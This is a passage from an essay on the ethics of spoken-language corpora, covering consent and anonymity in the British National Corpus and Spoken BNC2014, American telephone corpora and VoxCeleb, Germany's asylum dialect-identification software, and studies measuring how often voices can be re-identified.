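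An unaltered voice is hard to reconcile with a promise of complete anonymity. Ten years earlier, Brew (2002) had argued in *Corpus Sanitation* that releasing the BNC's sound would be too risky, because people can recognise a speaker from voice quality and style even without a name. He saw no technical solution, since bleeping out names still leaves speakers recognisable and spoils the recordings for some experiments on how people understand speech. He recommended telling participants at the outset exactly what would happen to their data. He thought researchers who had promised anonymity had to keep that promise, even if it meant not distributing the recordings.

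By that standard, Oxford should not have put the recordings online. The speakers had agreed to let researchers use the tapes, at a time when hardly anyone could have imagined downloading them at home. Asking the speakers again would have been difficult because the compilers had removed names and addresses from the logs to protect them. Oxford could have kept the recordings in the library or released them only to approved applicants. Instead, it asks users to register with an email address, a name or institution, and a few words about their plans. Users must also accept the original limits on use, but there is no login page, so this is much closer to open download than to controlled access.

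The release has been useful to researchers. *Better data for more researchers* (Hoffmann and Arndt-Lappe, 2021) describes a search website that lets users hear more than five million words of spontaneous speech from the BNC. CABNC's *A conversation analytic transcription of a spoken subcorpus of the BNC* invites volunteers to download the sound and transcribe 1,436 of the conversations in finer detail. Both uses seem close to what the speakers were told about, except that strangers can now listen to them from anywhere.

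### Asking everyone first

Twenty years after the BNC, Lancaster University and Cambridge University Press built the Spoken BNC2014 as a successor to its conversational part. Love notes that by then UK social science no longer accepted secret recording.

| | Conversations in the original BNC | Spoken BNC2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of recording | Early 1990s | 2012–2016 |
| Speakers | 1,408 | 668 |
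| Words | 4.2 million | 11.5 million |
| When the other speakers learned of the recording | Mostly afterwards | Beforehand, with a consent form to sign |
| Who supplied details about them | The volunteer | Each speaker |
| Sound | Most of it online since 2012, with names muted | Not released with the transcripts |

Volunteers, many of whom had read about the project in the press, recorded conversations on their own phones. *The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017) explains that the team paid them £18 per hour of usable recording, but only after they had handed in a completed consent form for every speaker. The forms gave the team the evidence of consent that the BNC's makers had lacked. But the payment rule also gave volunteers a financial reason to press reluctant speakers to sign, and the researchers still had no contact with those speakers.

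Asking for consent before recording changed what people recorded. The original volunteers had captured chance encounters throughout the day, whereas the new ones recorded conversations they had arranged for the purpose. Love's comparison of swearing in the two corpora partly reassured him that the two are still comparable, but he called for more research on the effect of this change.

Speakers also gave much more personal information on the new forms, including their age, birthplace, education, current town and how long they had lived there. The corpus reproduces many of these answers in the speakers' own words. The team replaced speakers' names with codes, but a few of these details together may be enough to identify someone, as with CANDOR's survey answers. So the speakers in the newer corpus consented more fully but may also be easier to identify from the accompanying data.

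They are better protected in one respect, because the team withheld the audio. Lancaster University's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained in 2018 that someone would first have to bleep out names and addresses in 1,000 hours of recordings, which the team planned to do later. For the first year, researchers could consult the transcripts only through the university's server, which let the university monitor their use. Since autumn 2018, anyone who accepts the licence has been able to download the transcripts.

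### People who were talked about in their absence

Better consent forms don't protect people who are talked about in their absence. In the same discussion as Brew, Sampson (2002) pointed out that the BNC's speakers sometimes said very damaging things about others in passing, which they had no reason to worry about because they were only chatting. But acquaintances could easily identify some of the people mentioned, and strangers probably could with a little investigation. He argued that linguists have a responsibility not to turn such gossip into a permanent public record.

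Sampson (2011), in *Ethical review of spoken corpus collection*, returned to the subject when other linguists were complaining that ethics rules were too strict. He said that researchers came across damaging material of this kind in the BNC "not infrequently". He was fairly sure that some of it broke the European Data Protection Directive, though possibly not the weaker British law that implemented it.

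The day before, Du Bois (2011) had recommended treating a corpus as a publication, as his team had done with the Santa Barbara Corpus of Spoken American English. Researchers would tell people at the start that the transcripts and recordings would be published. Once the corpus was in libraries, anyone could use it forever, like a book. Sampson took this to mean that announcing publication in advance solved the problem, and answered with an example from the BNC. Some teenagers make a degrading remark about an absent schoolmate who can be identified from what they say. They might happily sign a release form, he wrote, but that would not make the consequences for the schoolmate acceptable. He thought publishing the remark might be legal in the United States, but certainly not in Europe.

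Du Bois's message was only about consent from the people on the recording, and he sent it before Sampson brought up the people they talk about. His model is a sound way to treat speakers honestly, and it is much fairer than telling them afterwards. But Sampson is right about the schoolmate, because her friends cannot give up her privacy for her. Telling speakers in advance may protect her a little by making them more careful, but the BNC recorded them secretly, so she did not have even that protection.

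McEnery and Hardie accept that researchers can hardly ask everyone mentioned in a conversation for consent, and recommend changing all names. They warn that if a speaker accuses someone of a crime, careless anonymisation could lead to a police investigation. Changing names is a sensible minimum, but the UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* says it is "rarely sufficient" on its own. A schoolmate may still be recognisable from her class, her boyfriend and something that happened at a party.

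Reynolds (2011) suggested that researchers should remove damaging statements from the data, and did not expect ethics boards to achieve this. At 250 words a minute, one person could read all 4.2 million words of the BNC's conversations in 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The harder part is judging what would hurt someone and which clues would identify them. Cutting whole passages would be safer than cutting only the clues. It would remove some of the gossip that linguists might want to study, but losing the worst of it seems acceptable in a corpus of this size.

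Nobody appears to have documented harm to a speaker or a third party. Wynne (2014), in *anonymity in BNC*, agreed with Sampson that the anonymity was imperfect, but knew of no problems, "legal or otherwise", in the twenty years since the corpus came out. He worked at Oxford, which distributes the BNC, so he might well have heard about a formal complaint. He was less likely to hear about resentment and unhappiness, harms that Brew considered much more probable than a court case.

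Wynne also presumed that the risk diminishes over time. The risk that old classmates will identify a speaker probably does, since a teenager from 1992 is now about 50 and few people remember who went to which party. The risk from software may not, because language models can now combine scattered clues and search the web for a match, as Wen and Li did with interviews.

### Newer European corpora

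Some European researchers now work under stricter rules about speakers. Johannessen (2011) reported that Norway treated all corpora with sound or video as sensitive, and that researchers were supposed to use them only for purposes they had explained to the speakers beforehand. The successor to the secretly recorded London–Lund Corpus includes audio, and *Challenges of releasing audio material for spoken data* (Pöldvere, Frid and colleagues, 2021) describes anonymising personal information in the recordings before release.

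Access to the Parallel European Corpus of Informal Interaction (PECII) requires permission and is for research purposes, according to Slator's *Breakfasts, Game Nights, Car Rides The PECII Corpus for Natural Language Interactions*. Version 2.25, which the Leibniz Institute for the German Language released in February 2026, has nearly 77 hours of sound and video in German, British English, Italian and Polish. The recordings show family breakfasts, game nights and car rides, and researchers use them to study how people correct one another, for example over table manners. The article reports that researchers usually set up fixed cameras and then either left or joined in. It does not mention masking names or any rule about people who come up in conversation.

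Requiring permission to use PECII therefore has to provide much of the protection for people who are mentioned but absent. Unlike consent and masking, it works even if nobody knows who those people are. One of the car rides lasts more than two hours, and speakers could easily discuss a neighbour in that time. Controlled access would leave those remarks in the recording but make the neighbour's acquaintances much less likely to hear them.

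## American telephone corpora: later use in speaker recognition, asylum checks and voice models

Texas Instruments recorded Americans on the telephone for a corpus called Switchboard. It told them in writing that engineers would use their voices to develop speech technology, including software that identifies speakers. Hardly anyone taped for the British National Corpus at about the same time could have expected speech engineers to use the recordings. Three other collections of telephone calls, CALLFRIEND, Mixer and Fisher, followed Switchboard. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a group of universities, libraries, companies and government laboratories based at the University of Pennsylvania, distributes all four. It also supplied most of the recordings that the German asylum office bought to train software that estimates where applicants come from.

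### What the callers agreed to

| | Switchboard | CALLFRIEND | Mixer | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1990–1992 | By July 1997 | 2000s, with the last phases in 2007–2010 | 2003 |
| Size | About 2,400 calls | 60 calls for each of two American dialect groups, plus 11 other languages and varieties | 5,000 to 20,000 calls per dataset | 11,699 calls |
| Funder | DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency | US Department of Defense | US defence backing | DARPA programme |
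| Main purpose | Speech recognition and speaker identification | Language identification | Speaker recognition | Turning speech into text |
| What callers were told | Their speech would join a public database for these purposes | The call would be recorded | To discuss a set topic and withhold personal information | A topic to discuss; otherwise unclear |

A Switchboard volunteer dialled a free number and keyed in a personal code. A computer announced a topic, such as fishing or capital punishment, and telephoned another volunteer to discuss it with the caller. The two could introduce themselves unrecorded until the caller pressed a button, after which the computer recorded them for up to ten minutes. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD* manual, most volunteers earned $5 a call. Some worked for Texas Instruments itself, and others came through government agencies and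 DARPA's contractors.

The consent form was short and fairly clear. Recordings and transcripts would be "part of a publicly available database" for universities, government laboratories, contractors and "other qualified persons" to use in work on speech recognition, speech understanding and speaker identification. Texas Instruments promised not to tell these users which recordings were whose, and not to release names, addresses, telephone numbers or social security numbers. Anyone who had a problem with a call could phone within five days to have it erased. Five days isn't long, but people could reconsider after they knew what they had said, which CANDOR's procedure did not allow.

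These promises fell well short of anonymity. The corpus gives each speaker's sex, year of birth, education and dialect region. Only 21 speakers came from New England, so someone who knew that a New Englander of a certain age had taken part could probably find all her calls. In the manual's sample transcript, one speaker addresses the other by her first name in the opening seconds, and she soon mentions Dallas and says she is originally from California.

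Switchboard's makers disguised telephone numbers by replacing the last four digits with a counter that started at 0000. But the manual also includes sample tables that list ten-digit numbers beside speakers' codes, and the last four digits of those numbers don't fit this scheme. If they are the original numbers, someone with a 1991 telephone directory could have linked some recordings to names.

The LDC charges for its recordings. Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues (2025) report in *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* that a subscription costs $3,850 for universities and $27,500 for companies, and that a licence for a single dataset costs $100 to $300. A fee and a licence deter casual users and leave a record of who has the data, but neither involves assessing how an applicant plans to use the data, as controlled access can. The catalogue entry by Godfrey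 and Holliman (1993), *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, also points to free tables of speakers' details and a free, annotated version of 1,155 conversations. As with CANDOR, some of the most useful material for identifying a speaker is easier to get than the recordings.

CALLFRIEND's callers probably revealed more, because they were talking to people they knew. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Description of the CallFriend telephone speech corpus for American English* (1997), each caller could ring anyone for up to 30 minutes, and most chose relatives or close friends. The caller received $20 and a free long-distance call. Both sides had to agree to recording before the call went ahead, which is better than the BNC's practice of telling people afterwards, though a friend who answered may have found it awkward to refuse. It is unclear whether either side knew that the recordings were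 meant to help the Department of Defense develop software that recognises what language somebody is speaking.

Some of these calls now circulate under two sets of rules. A 1997 notice in the LINGUIST List's *FYI* offered CALLFRIEND to non-members of the LDC for research only, at $600 per language or dialect. The LDC later gave some of the calls to the TalkBank archive, whose rules forbid building its data into large language models. The linguist Yaeger-Dror and her students transcribed these calls. An accompanying table gives callers' ages, schooling, home areas and the first six digits of a telephone number. It lists one caller as 14 years old, and the LDC's description of the collection mentions no rule about minors.

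Fisher was much larger. *The Fisher Corpus* (2004) describes more than 16,000 English calls collected for a DARPA programme on automatic transcription. The published corpus has 11,699 of them, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Fisher English Training Speech Data, Part 2*. The first half is 984 hours long, according to the consortium's *Fisher English Training Speech Part 1 Transcripts* (2004), and the second is about 975.

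### Uses the makers planned

The Switchboard form named training software to recognise speakers as a use of the recordings, so this is not a secondary use. The design also suited this purpose, because 48 people took part in 20 or more calls. That gave engineers about an hour of each voice, enough to train a system on some calls and test it on others. A successor was made only for speaker recognition. Graff, Canavan and Zipperlen (1998), in *Switchboard-2 Phase I*, describe 3,638 calls among 657 people, collected for a project that the Department of Defense sponsored.

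Mixer continued this work with more languages and kinds of microphone. More than 2,900 people made calls in 19 languages for its third phase. The languages across the phases included Arabic, Farsi, Urdu, Russian and several kinds of Chinese. Leschanowsky and colleagues think this choice reflects American security interests.

The Mixer project also asked people for their height, weight, occupation, ethnicity and smoking habits. Engineers have used such answers to build software that estimates a speaker's age or detects smokers from their voices. Volunteers for speaker recognition research might not have expected that an insurer, for example, could use such software. Leschanowsky and colleagues found that more than 80% of speakers had no smoking status recorded, so most people either declined to answer or were never asked.

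The LDC still releases recordings for purposes of this kind. *AnnoDIFP Session Audio and Transcripts* (Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues, 2025) presents interviews with 366 people, paired with their scores on two personality questionnaires, for developing software that predicts personality. One questionnaire covers the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, so they knew that researchers were interested in their personalities. If an employer later used such software to screen job applicants, the applicants might not know that it was assessing their personalities.

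### How a few datasets came to dominate

Leschanowsky and colleagues wanted to know which recordings speaker recognition depends on, so they searched papers from 2012 to 2021 at Interspeech, a leading conference on speech research, for terms such as "speaker verification" in the title or abstract. They found 702 papers, dropped 29, including overviews and papers that named no dataset, and listed the training and test data in the other 673. When a paper named only a range, such as the official test sets of 2004 to 2008, they counted every set in the range, which may have inflated the figures for those sets.

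The papers drew on 185 families of training data and 164 families of test data, but a handful accounted for much of the use. For years the most used were the evaluation sets of NIST, the US standards agency, which consisted mainly of calls from Switchboard and Mixer. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports 136 uses of the 2004 set for training. A few thousand people who had talked on the phone for a small payment helped to shape a technology that banks, police forces and immigration authorities now use.

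VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, then became the most widely used dataset. In 2020 and 2021, more than half of all evaluations used its first part. Most papers reported tests on only one dataset, and a popular subset of VoxCeleb contains just 40 speakers, mostly American men, whose names all begin with E. A system that scores very well on those 40 might still repeatedly reject an elderly bank customer with a strong regional accent. Leschanowsky and colleagues looked at only one conference, and they acknowledge that they are speculating when they assume companies follow the same habits as academic researchers.

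Leschanowsky and colleagues report that the LDC kept callers' names and contact details separate from the recordings. Callers were supposed to withhold personal information, but the set topics included politics and religion. In some Mixer interviews, researchers encouraged people to talk informally about their past and their families. Leschanowsky and colleagues know of no later attempt to remove personal information from the recordings or to assess the risk of re-identification.

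Users cannot tell when the same person appears in different Switchboard releases. Engineers consider this a defect, because a system might be tested on a voice that was in its training data. It also gives callers modest privacy protection, although speaker verification software could probably now match their voices across releases.

### VoxCeleb: voices taken from YouTube

Researchers at the University of Oxford built VoxCeleb without asking the people in it for consent. They began with a list of well-known people and downloaded videos of them. Software tracked the faces, detected which one was speaking and used face recognition to confirm the speaker's identity. The dataset's two parts, released in 2017 and 2018, contain more than 1.2 million clips of 7,363 speakers.

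The researchers first justified the collection by saying that the videos were already public. They later added a privacy notice that relies on an exemption in British data protection law, which excuses researchers from notifying people individually when that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Relying on the exemption is not the same as getting consent, and Leschanowsky and colleagues doubt that it should apply to a technology with military roots and wide use in surveillance.

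Switchboard's callers have more privacy to lose than the celebrities in VoxCeleb, whose voices are already linked to their names and whose interviews were usually meant for an audience. A caller who talked to a stranger about drug testing at work did not expect acquaintances to listen. But the celebrities had no say in being included, and agreeing to an interview is not the same as agreeing to help build voice recognition. VoxCeleb was also free, which probably helped it displace the LDC's corpora. Researchers who had mostly used recordings of paid volunteers moved to recordings of people they had never contacted, partly because these were cheaper and easier to get. VoxCeleb's public download link has since gone, but researchers already had copies.

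### The German asylum office's dialect test

Software can also use a voice to guess where a person comes from. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) does this with its "dialect identification assistance system" (DIAS). According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the office introduced it in 2017, after a German far-right extremist known as Franco A. obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

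Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains the procedure, which applies to people over 14 who have no identity documents or whose documents look suspect:

1. An official dials an internal number and hands the applicant the phone.
2. The applicant describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes.
3. The software compares the recording with statistical models of the languages and dialects it covers. It looks at the sounds, how often each occurs, and sentence structure.
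4. It produces a percentage for each dialect, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
5. The official checks whether the most likely dialect fits the applicant's stated origin, and the result goes into the file for the asylum hearing.

The office ran the test 15,052 times in 2021, according to the government's answer to a question in the Bundestag, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Half of those tested were Syrian. At the time, the software covered five varieties of Arabic. The office added Persian, Dari and Pashto in July 2022, but stopped using the Pashto model in April 2023.

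According to the same answer, most of the training data came from the LDC and a small part from Clickworker, a company that pays people online for small tasks. The Levantine model was trained on 6,680 recordings, the Iraqi one on 1,158 and the Dari one on only 614. The list of LDC corpora the office bought does not appear to be public. CALLFRIEND is an obvious candidate because, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CALLFRIEND American English-Non-Southern Dialect Second Edition*, it was designed for language identification and includes Egyptian Arabic and Farsi. Mixer also has calls in Arabic and Farsi, but there is no evidence that the office used either corpus.

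DIAS sorts applicants by dialect. An official who reads a result learns nothing about the people whose recordings trained DIAS, so the test poses no direct threat to their privacy. It can harm the applicants, who had no part in the recordings, but some of the recorded speakers might still object to this use. A woman from Damascus who talked to her sister for a language study may not want her voice to help an official doubt another Syrian's account.

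The office has also trained the Arabic models on its own speech samples, which the government describes as anonymised. These samples may well come from earlier applicants. If so, people who had to supply a voice sample for their own cases also helped to build the test for later applicants. Unless the office altered the voices, removing the names would only have de-identified the samples, not anonymised them.

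### How reliable the test is

The government put the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and about 85% after further training in 2021. The newer models had lower rates, at 73% for Persian and Dari and 78% for Pashto. BAMF's reply to a freedom of information request, *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), gave the 85% figure but said that DIAS has no "error rate", because its results are only an indication of origin.

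With an 85% recognition rate, the software still gets about 15% of its test recordings wrong. Suppose 1,000 applicants take the test, 900 of them honest about their origin and 100 not, and the software classifies 85% of each group correctly. Its results would contradict 135 honest applicants and 85 dishonest ones, so about six in ten contradictory results would concern people who had told the truth. Nobody outside the office knows the real proportions, but a contradictory result is weaker evidence of a false claim when a larger share of applicants are honest.

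The results also vary widely by nationality. According to the Bundestag answer, which covers first-time applicants without passports, the software's result did not support the stated origin of 3% of Moroccans, 29% of Syrians and 72% of Yemenis in the first half of 2022. The figure for Yemenis had been 9% the year before. Yemeni applicants are unlikely to have become so much less truthful within a year, and a change in the software or in the mix of people tested might explain the jump. The software has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic, and the figure for Sudanese applicants was 71%. But it was also 41% for Egyptians, who do have a model, so missing models cannot fully explain the high figures.

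Linguists have more basic doubts, because a person's speech changes over a lifetime, particularly after years in other countries, and dialects cross national borders. Someone who grew up near a border or speaks a minority dialect is therefore more likely to get a misleading result. Officials may also find these people's origin the hardest to judge by other means.

Mark Liberman, the LDC's director, is among the sceptics, even though the LDC was the main supplier. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he called drawing clear lines between everyday spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". He stressed that he was no expert on these languages, and his remark was not about Arabic. It is more convincing for Persian and Dari, which are closely related, than for Pashto, which is a separate language.

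The office responds to such criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. The result does not count as proof for or against what applicants say. They can respond to it at the hearing, and if doubts remain, the office can commission a linguist to analyse a new recording of about 30 minutes. This process is a real safeguard, but applicants cannot order the analysis themselves, and the government describes such analysis as an option for exceptional cases.

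Outsiders also have little means of checking how much weight officials give the percentages. The government told parliament in 2018 that every result goes on file, but that it did not know how many refusals had followed a negative result (Bundestag, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, 2018). According to Verfassungsblog, the office still cannot explain exactly how officials weigh the result, and it does not specifically train them to avoid relying too much on software. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the findings were still unpublished by June 2026. The office has withheld its data protection assessment, arguing that applicants could use the details to practise a more convenient dialect. That is a fair reason to keep some technical details secret, but the office could still publish error rates for each nationality.

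### From transcribing calls to holding a conversation

Fisher's makers built the corpus to help computers transcribe speech. Developers of spoken dialogue systems need recordings with each speaker on a separate track, and Fisher is one of the few large corpora that provide them. Researchers have also used it to test ways of disguising voices, which could benefit people like the callers.

A dialogue system trained on such calls can learn when people pause, how they interrupt and where they murmur agreement. It learns these general habits from thousands of speakers, and the training doesn't require their identities. In that sense the use is less intrusive than speaker recognition, which depends on what makes each voice distinctive. But the resulting system can take a caller's place in a conversation, and some people who were happy to help a computer take dictation might not want to contribute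 to that. Callers would have a much stronger objection if a developer also used the calls to teach a system to imitate particular voices.

### Whether consent from decades ago is enough

There is a good case that the consent given for Switchboard covers training voice models. The volunteers were adults who signed a form that named speaker identification and speech understanding, and the accompanying letter began by describing a future in which "computers will understand human speech". A conversational machine is a fairly natural extension of that. The volunteers also knew that government laboratories and contractors would have access to the recordings, and they had five days to change their minds. If consent lapsed whenever a technology improved, no one could consent to research intended to improve it.

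The argument against this later use is that better speaker recognition changed the risk to the volunteers. In 1991, Texas Instruments could reasonably think that it protected callers by not telling anyone which recordings were theirs. Now someone with a named recording of a caller can search for the same voice in the corpus without the company's help. The callers gave their voices to develop the technology that has weakened the promise made to them. Leschanowsky and colleagues ask whether people in Switchboard and Mixer would still agree if they understood what voice cloning can do. Some surely would not, though no one can tell how many from a 1991 form.

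The form is good evidence that callers accepted the development of speaker recognition, reasonable evidence that they would accept dialogue systems, and poor evidence that they accepted being searched for or imitated. CALLFRIEND's callers are in a weaker position, because all that is known is that they agreed to be recorded. Asking people again would be fairest. This was once feasible for Switchboard, because Texas Instruments kept the signed forms with the callers' personal details, but after more than thirty years many of the addresses will be useless and some of the callers will have died.

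Even fully informed consent from every caller would not protect an asylum applicant whom DIAS misjudges. That protection depends on the terms of sale and the law. A distributor could refuse to license recordings for asylum decisions, or require buyers to publish error rates before they use a system. Neither condition requires tracing the callers, but both would apply only to future sales, since the German office already has its data.

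## A test with clinical recordings: how often a voice can be matched to a name

Switchboard's promise not to reveal who is speaking in each recording protects callers only if nobody can match their voices to named recordings. Wiepert, Malin and colleagues tested how often software could make that match in *Risk of re-identification for shared clinical speech recordings* (2022), which they revised in 2023 and published in 2024 as *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*. Most of them worked at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre that records patients' speech to assess neurological disease, and they wanted to know whether hospitals could share such recordings safely.

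### An adversary with a collection of named voices

The researchers imagined an adversary who collects named recordings from a site such as YouTube, obtains a shared dataset without names, and tries to identify as many of its speakers as possible. No available dataset pairs patients' clinical recordings with web clips of the same patients, so the team used VoxCeleb's celebrity interviews for both the named and unnamed recordings. The named set contained all the clips of 1,000 to 7,205 celebrities, and the unnamed set contained one clip from each of 150 to 1,000 people.

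Only five people were in both sets. Wiepert and colleagues chose a small overlap because an adversary's collection would probably include few participants in a medical study. Many people never post their voices online, or do so without their names.

The matching system computed speaker embeddings with ECAPA-TDNN. A second program learned how much one person's embeddings vary and how much different people's embeddings differ, then scored each pair. The team did not set the threshold at the equal error rate, because over millions of comparisons that would bury the true matches under false ones. Instead they chose the threshold with the lowest cost:

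cost = (cost of a miss × misses × p) + (cost of a false match × false matches × (1 − p))

The team set the penalty for a miss at 0.1, the penalty for a false match at 10, and p, the expected share of pairs that really match, at 0.001. These settings gave false matches about 100,000 times the weight of misses.

### More comparisons, more false matches

The number of comparisons is the size of the known set times the size of the unknown set. On average, the system found about two of the five people regardless of search size, but false matches became more common as the search grew. If there are r false matches for every true one, the share of reported matches that are correct is 1/(1 + r).

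| Comparisons | False matches per true match | Reported matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 3 million | About 1 | About 50% |
| 6 million | 1.41 | 41% |

An adversary who knew that exactly five people appeared in both sets of recordings, and kept only the five best matches, did little better. With six million comparisons, about 45% of those matches were correct.

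Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is small when the search is large. However, even the largest search returned only about five names on average, two of them correct. Someone could check five names in an afternoon by listening to the recordings and reading about the people. The study did not test such manual checking.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the overlap. If 50 of the 1,000 unknown speakers had named recordings in the adversary's collection, instead of five, the system would find about 20 of them at the same rates and make slightly fewer than three false matches. About 88% of its matches would then be correct. When the team tested complete overlap, more than 99% of matches were correct even at six million comparisons.

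The researchers suggest that hospitals can reduce the risk by releasing larger datasets, but their test kept the overlap at five people as the sets grew. A larger release would normally include more people with named recordings online. If the overlap doubled along with the release, true and false matches would both double, and the share of correct matches would stay the same.

The test may also overstate the risk in two ways. The team's copy of ECAPA-TDNN was trained on most of the same VoxCeleb recordings, which they acknowledge probably made it unusually good at telling these voices apart. They also withheld only one clip of each overlapping speaker from the known set. VoxCeleb usually has several clips from each video, so the system may sometimes have matched two parts of the same interview, recorded in the same room with the same microphone.

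### Searching a corpus for one person

An employer or a former partner would more likely search for one person than for everyone. Suppose someone has a named recording of a colleague and compares it with every speaker in a corpus the size of CANDOR, which has 1,456. If the system wrongly accepts 1% of different-speaker pairs, the search produces about 15 false matches. At 0.01%, there is about one false match for every seven searches.

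Suppose also that the system accepts the colleague's own recording 90% of the time. If she is known to be in the corpus, about 6% of accepted matches are correct at the 1% rate and 86% at the 0.01% rate. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that she took part, the 86% falls to 38%. Mentioning at work that she joined a study therefore makes her easier to identify, even if she says nothing about the recording.

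*Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* (2024) applies the same arithmetic to 2,742 speakers. An error rate of 4.02% gives about 110 false matches, which the paper treats as a 1-in-110 chance of finding the right person. That understates the risk. The software ranks the matches, and the right speaker is likely to be near the top, so a searcher would not have to pick at random.

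*Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it helps to rank speakers by score instead of accepting everyone above a threshold. In tests with clips of about five seconds from Common Voice, the right speaker scored highest 82% of the time among 20 speakers and 35% of the time among 10,000. The system's equal error rate was roughly 10 to 20%, so a threshold set at that rate would have let through at least 1,000 false matches among 10,000 speakers. The right person was always among the candidates, which a real searcher could not count on. *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns, Drossos and colleagues, 2026) objects for similar reasons to judging disguised voices by the equal error rate.

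### How age, sex and region narrow the search

Facts about the speakers make a weak matching system more useful. Suppose the corpus of 1,456 people lists each speaker's sex, one of five age bands and one of ten home regions, all evenly spread. Someone who knows these facts about a colleague has about 15 candidates left. A system with a 1% false-match rate then produces about 0.15 false matches. To produce so few across the whole corpus, a system would need a false-match rate of 0.01%. Surveys released with video, like CANDOR's, can narrow a search this way.

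The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because people of the same sex, age and region tend to sound more alike. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.12% on a standard VoxCeleb test and 0.55% on a harder one that compares people of the same sex and nationality.

Wiepert and colleagues calculate that comparing only men with men would cut six million comparisons to 1.5 million. That is correct for a search that ignores women, but an adversary who also compared women with women would need three million, so knowing everyone's sex halves the number of comparisons in a full search.

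Leaving these facts out of a release does not fully hide them, because software can estimate some of them from the voice. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, studied 72 celebrities and found that sex, age band, accent and profession together made 38.9% of them unique within the group. From a single clip, their software identified sex correctly 99% of the time, accent 64% and age 76%, though the age result was only slightly better than a baseline of 71%. Using only its estimates of the four attributes, the software picked the right person in about a third of tries, compared with one in 72 by chance. With thousands of candidates, a far smaller share of people would be unique.

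Muller, Roberts and colleagues, whose collection of dysarthric speech includes several corpora of one person each, repeated the clinical study's method on three of them. When they compared each person with about 2,300 other speakers, between 2% and 14% of matches were correct for two of the people, but 82% were correct for the third. They could not tell whether that person's voice or the recording equipment was responsible. They also realised that a corpus description naming the country, illness, clinic, study protocol and date of agreement could let anyone with the clinic's patient list identify the speaker without voice matching, so they published only the language and type of illness.

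### Connected speech and isolated sounds

The second half of the clinical study used 19,195 recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had abnormal speech. The patients repeated sentences and words, read a passage aloud, repeated syllables quickly, and held a long "aaah". The known set contained up to 500 patients and the unknown set contained 55, and five patients were in both. In one version of the test, the known recordings were always of repeated sentences, the task most like ordinary speech from the web. In the other, the recordings in both sets came from the same task.

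| Task in the unknown recordings | Correct matches when the known recordings are sentences | Correct matches when both sets use this task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating sentences | 65% | 65% |
| Repeating words | 58% | 33% |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh" | 54% | 74% |
| One syllable, such as "puh", repeated | 11% | 46% |
| A long "aaah" | 1% | 72% |

These percentages come from the study's ratios of false to true matches. The last column is less certain because the article reports ten true matches for the same-task tests, although only five people overlapped, and does not explain the difference.

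Connected speech is easier to match to a podcast than a long "aaah" is, because a podcast is also connected speech. Each speaker moves between sounds with a particular rhythm and pronunciation, which a system can look for in other sentences. A long "aaah" has hardly any of these patterns. But it does reflect the speaker's throat and mouth, with little variation from wording or emphasis, so it is quite identifying when the adversary has another "aaah" to compare it with.

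Hospitals can therefore share isolated sounds more safely only as long as nobody has recordings of the same kind labelled with the speakers' names. Muller and colleagues point out that researchers can already get a corpus of held vowels and repeated syllables from people with motor neurone disease. Everyday conversation lacks this protection because the web has many recordings of named people talking.

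### Whether a speech disorder makes a voice easier to find

The clinical study cannot answer this, since nearly all its patients had abnormal speech and the celebrities did not. Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, compared groups of German adults directly, with 85 people in each:

| Group | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
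| Healthy speakers | 3.12% |
| Dysarthria | 2.91% |
| Dysphonia, a disorder of the voice itself | 2.40% |

Only the result for dysphonia differed significantly from that of the healthy speakers, but the people with dysphonia had used a different make of headset, which may explain the gap. Among children with a cleft lip and palate, a change of headset was associated with a much larger difference, 5.25% against 7.82%. How easily listeners could understand a speaker had almost no effect.

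*Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) found that people with Parkinson's disease were slightly harder to match than healthy speakers in most conditions, possibly because the system was not trained on disordered speech. Overall, there is little evidence that a disorder makes a voice much easier for software to match. A rare disorder could still expose someone by narrowing the candidates, and friends might recognise it at once.

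### Stronger systems, more speech, faces and words

Matching systems have improved since the clinical study. Li and colleagues achieved an equal error rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN on YouTube interviews. *VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the harder problem of finding known speakers while rejecting strangers. The system had five clips of each known speaker and was allowed to give a wrong name to 1% of strangers. It correctly named 98% of the people it should have found when there were 60 known speakers, and 87% when there were 6,000. When the limit on wrongly named strangers was 0.1%, the rate for 6,000 known speakers fell to 25%.

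Small overlap remains a problem even with better systems. If the 6,000-speaker system, at the 1% setting, searched for 1,000 participants of whom only five were known, it would name about four of them correctly and wrongly name about ten strangers. With 50 known participants, about 82% of the names would be correct.

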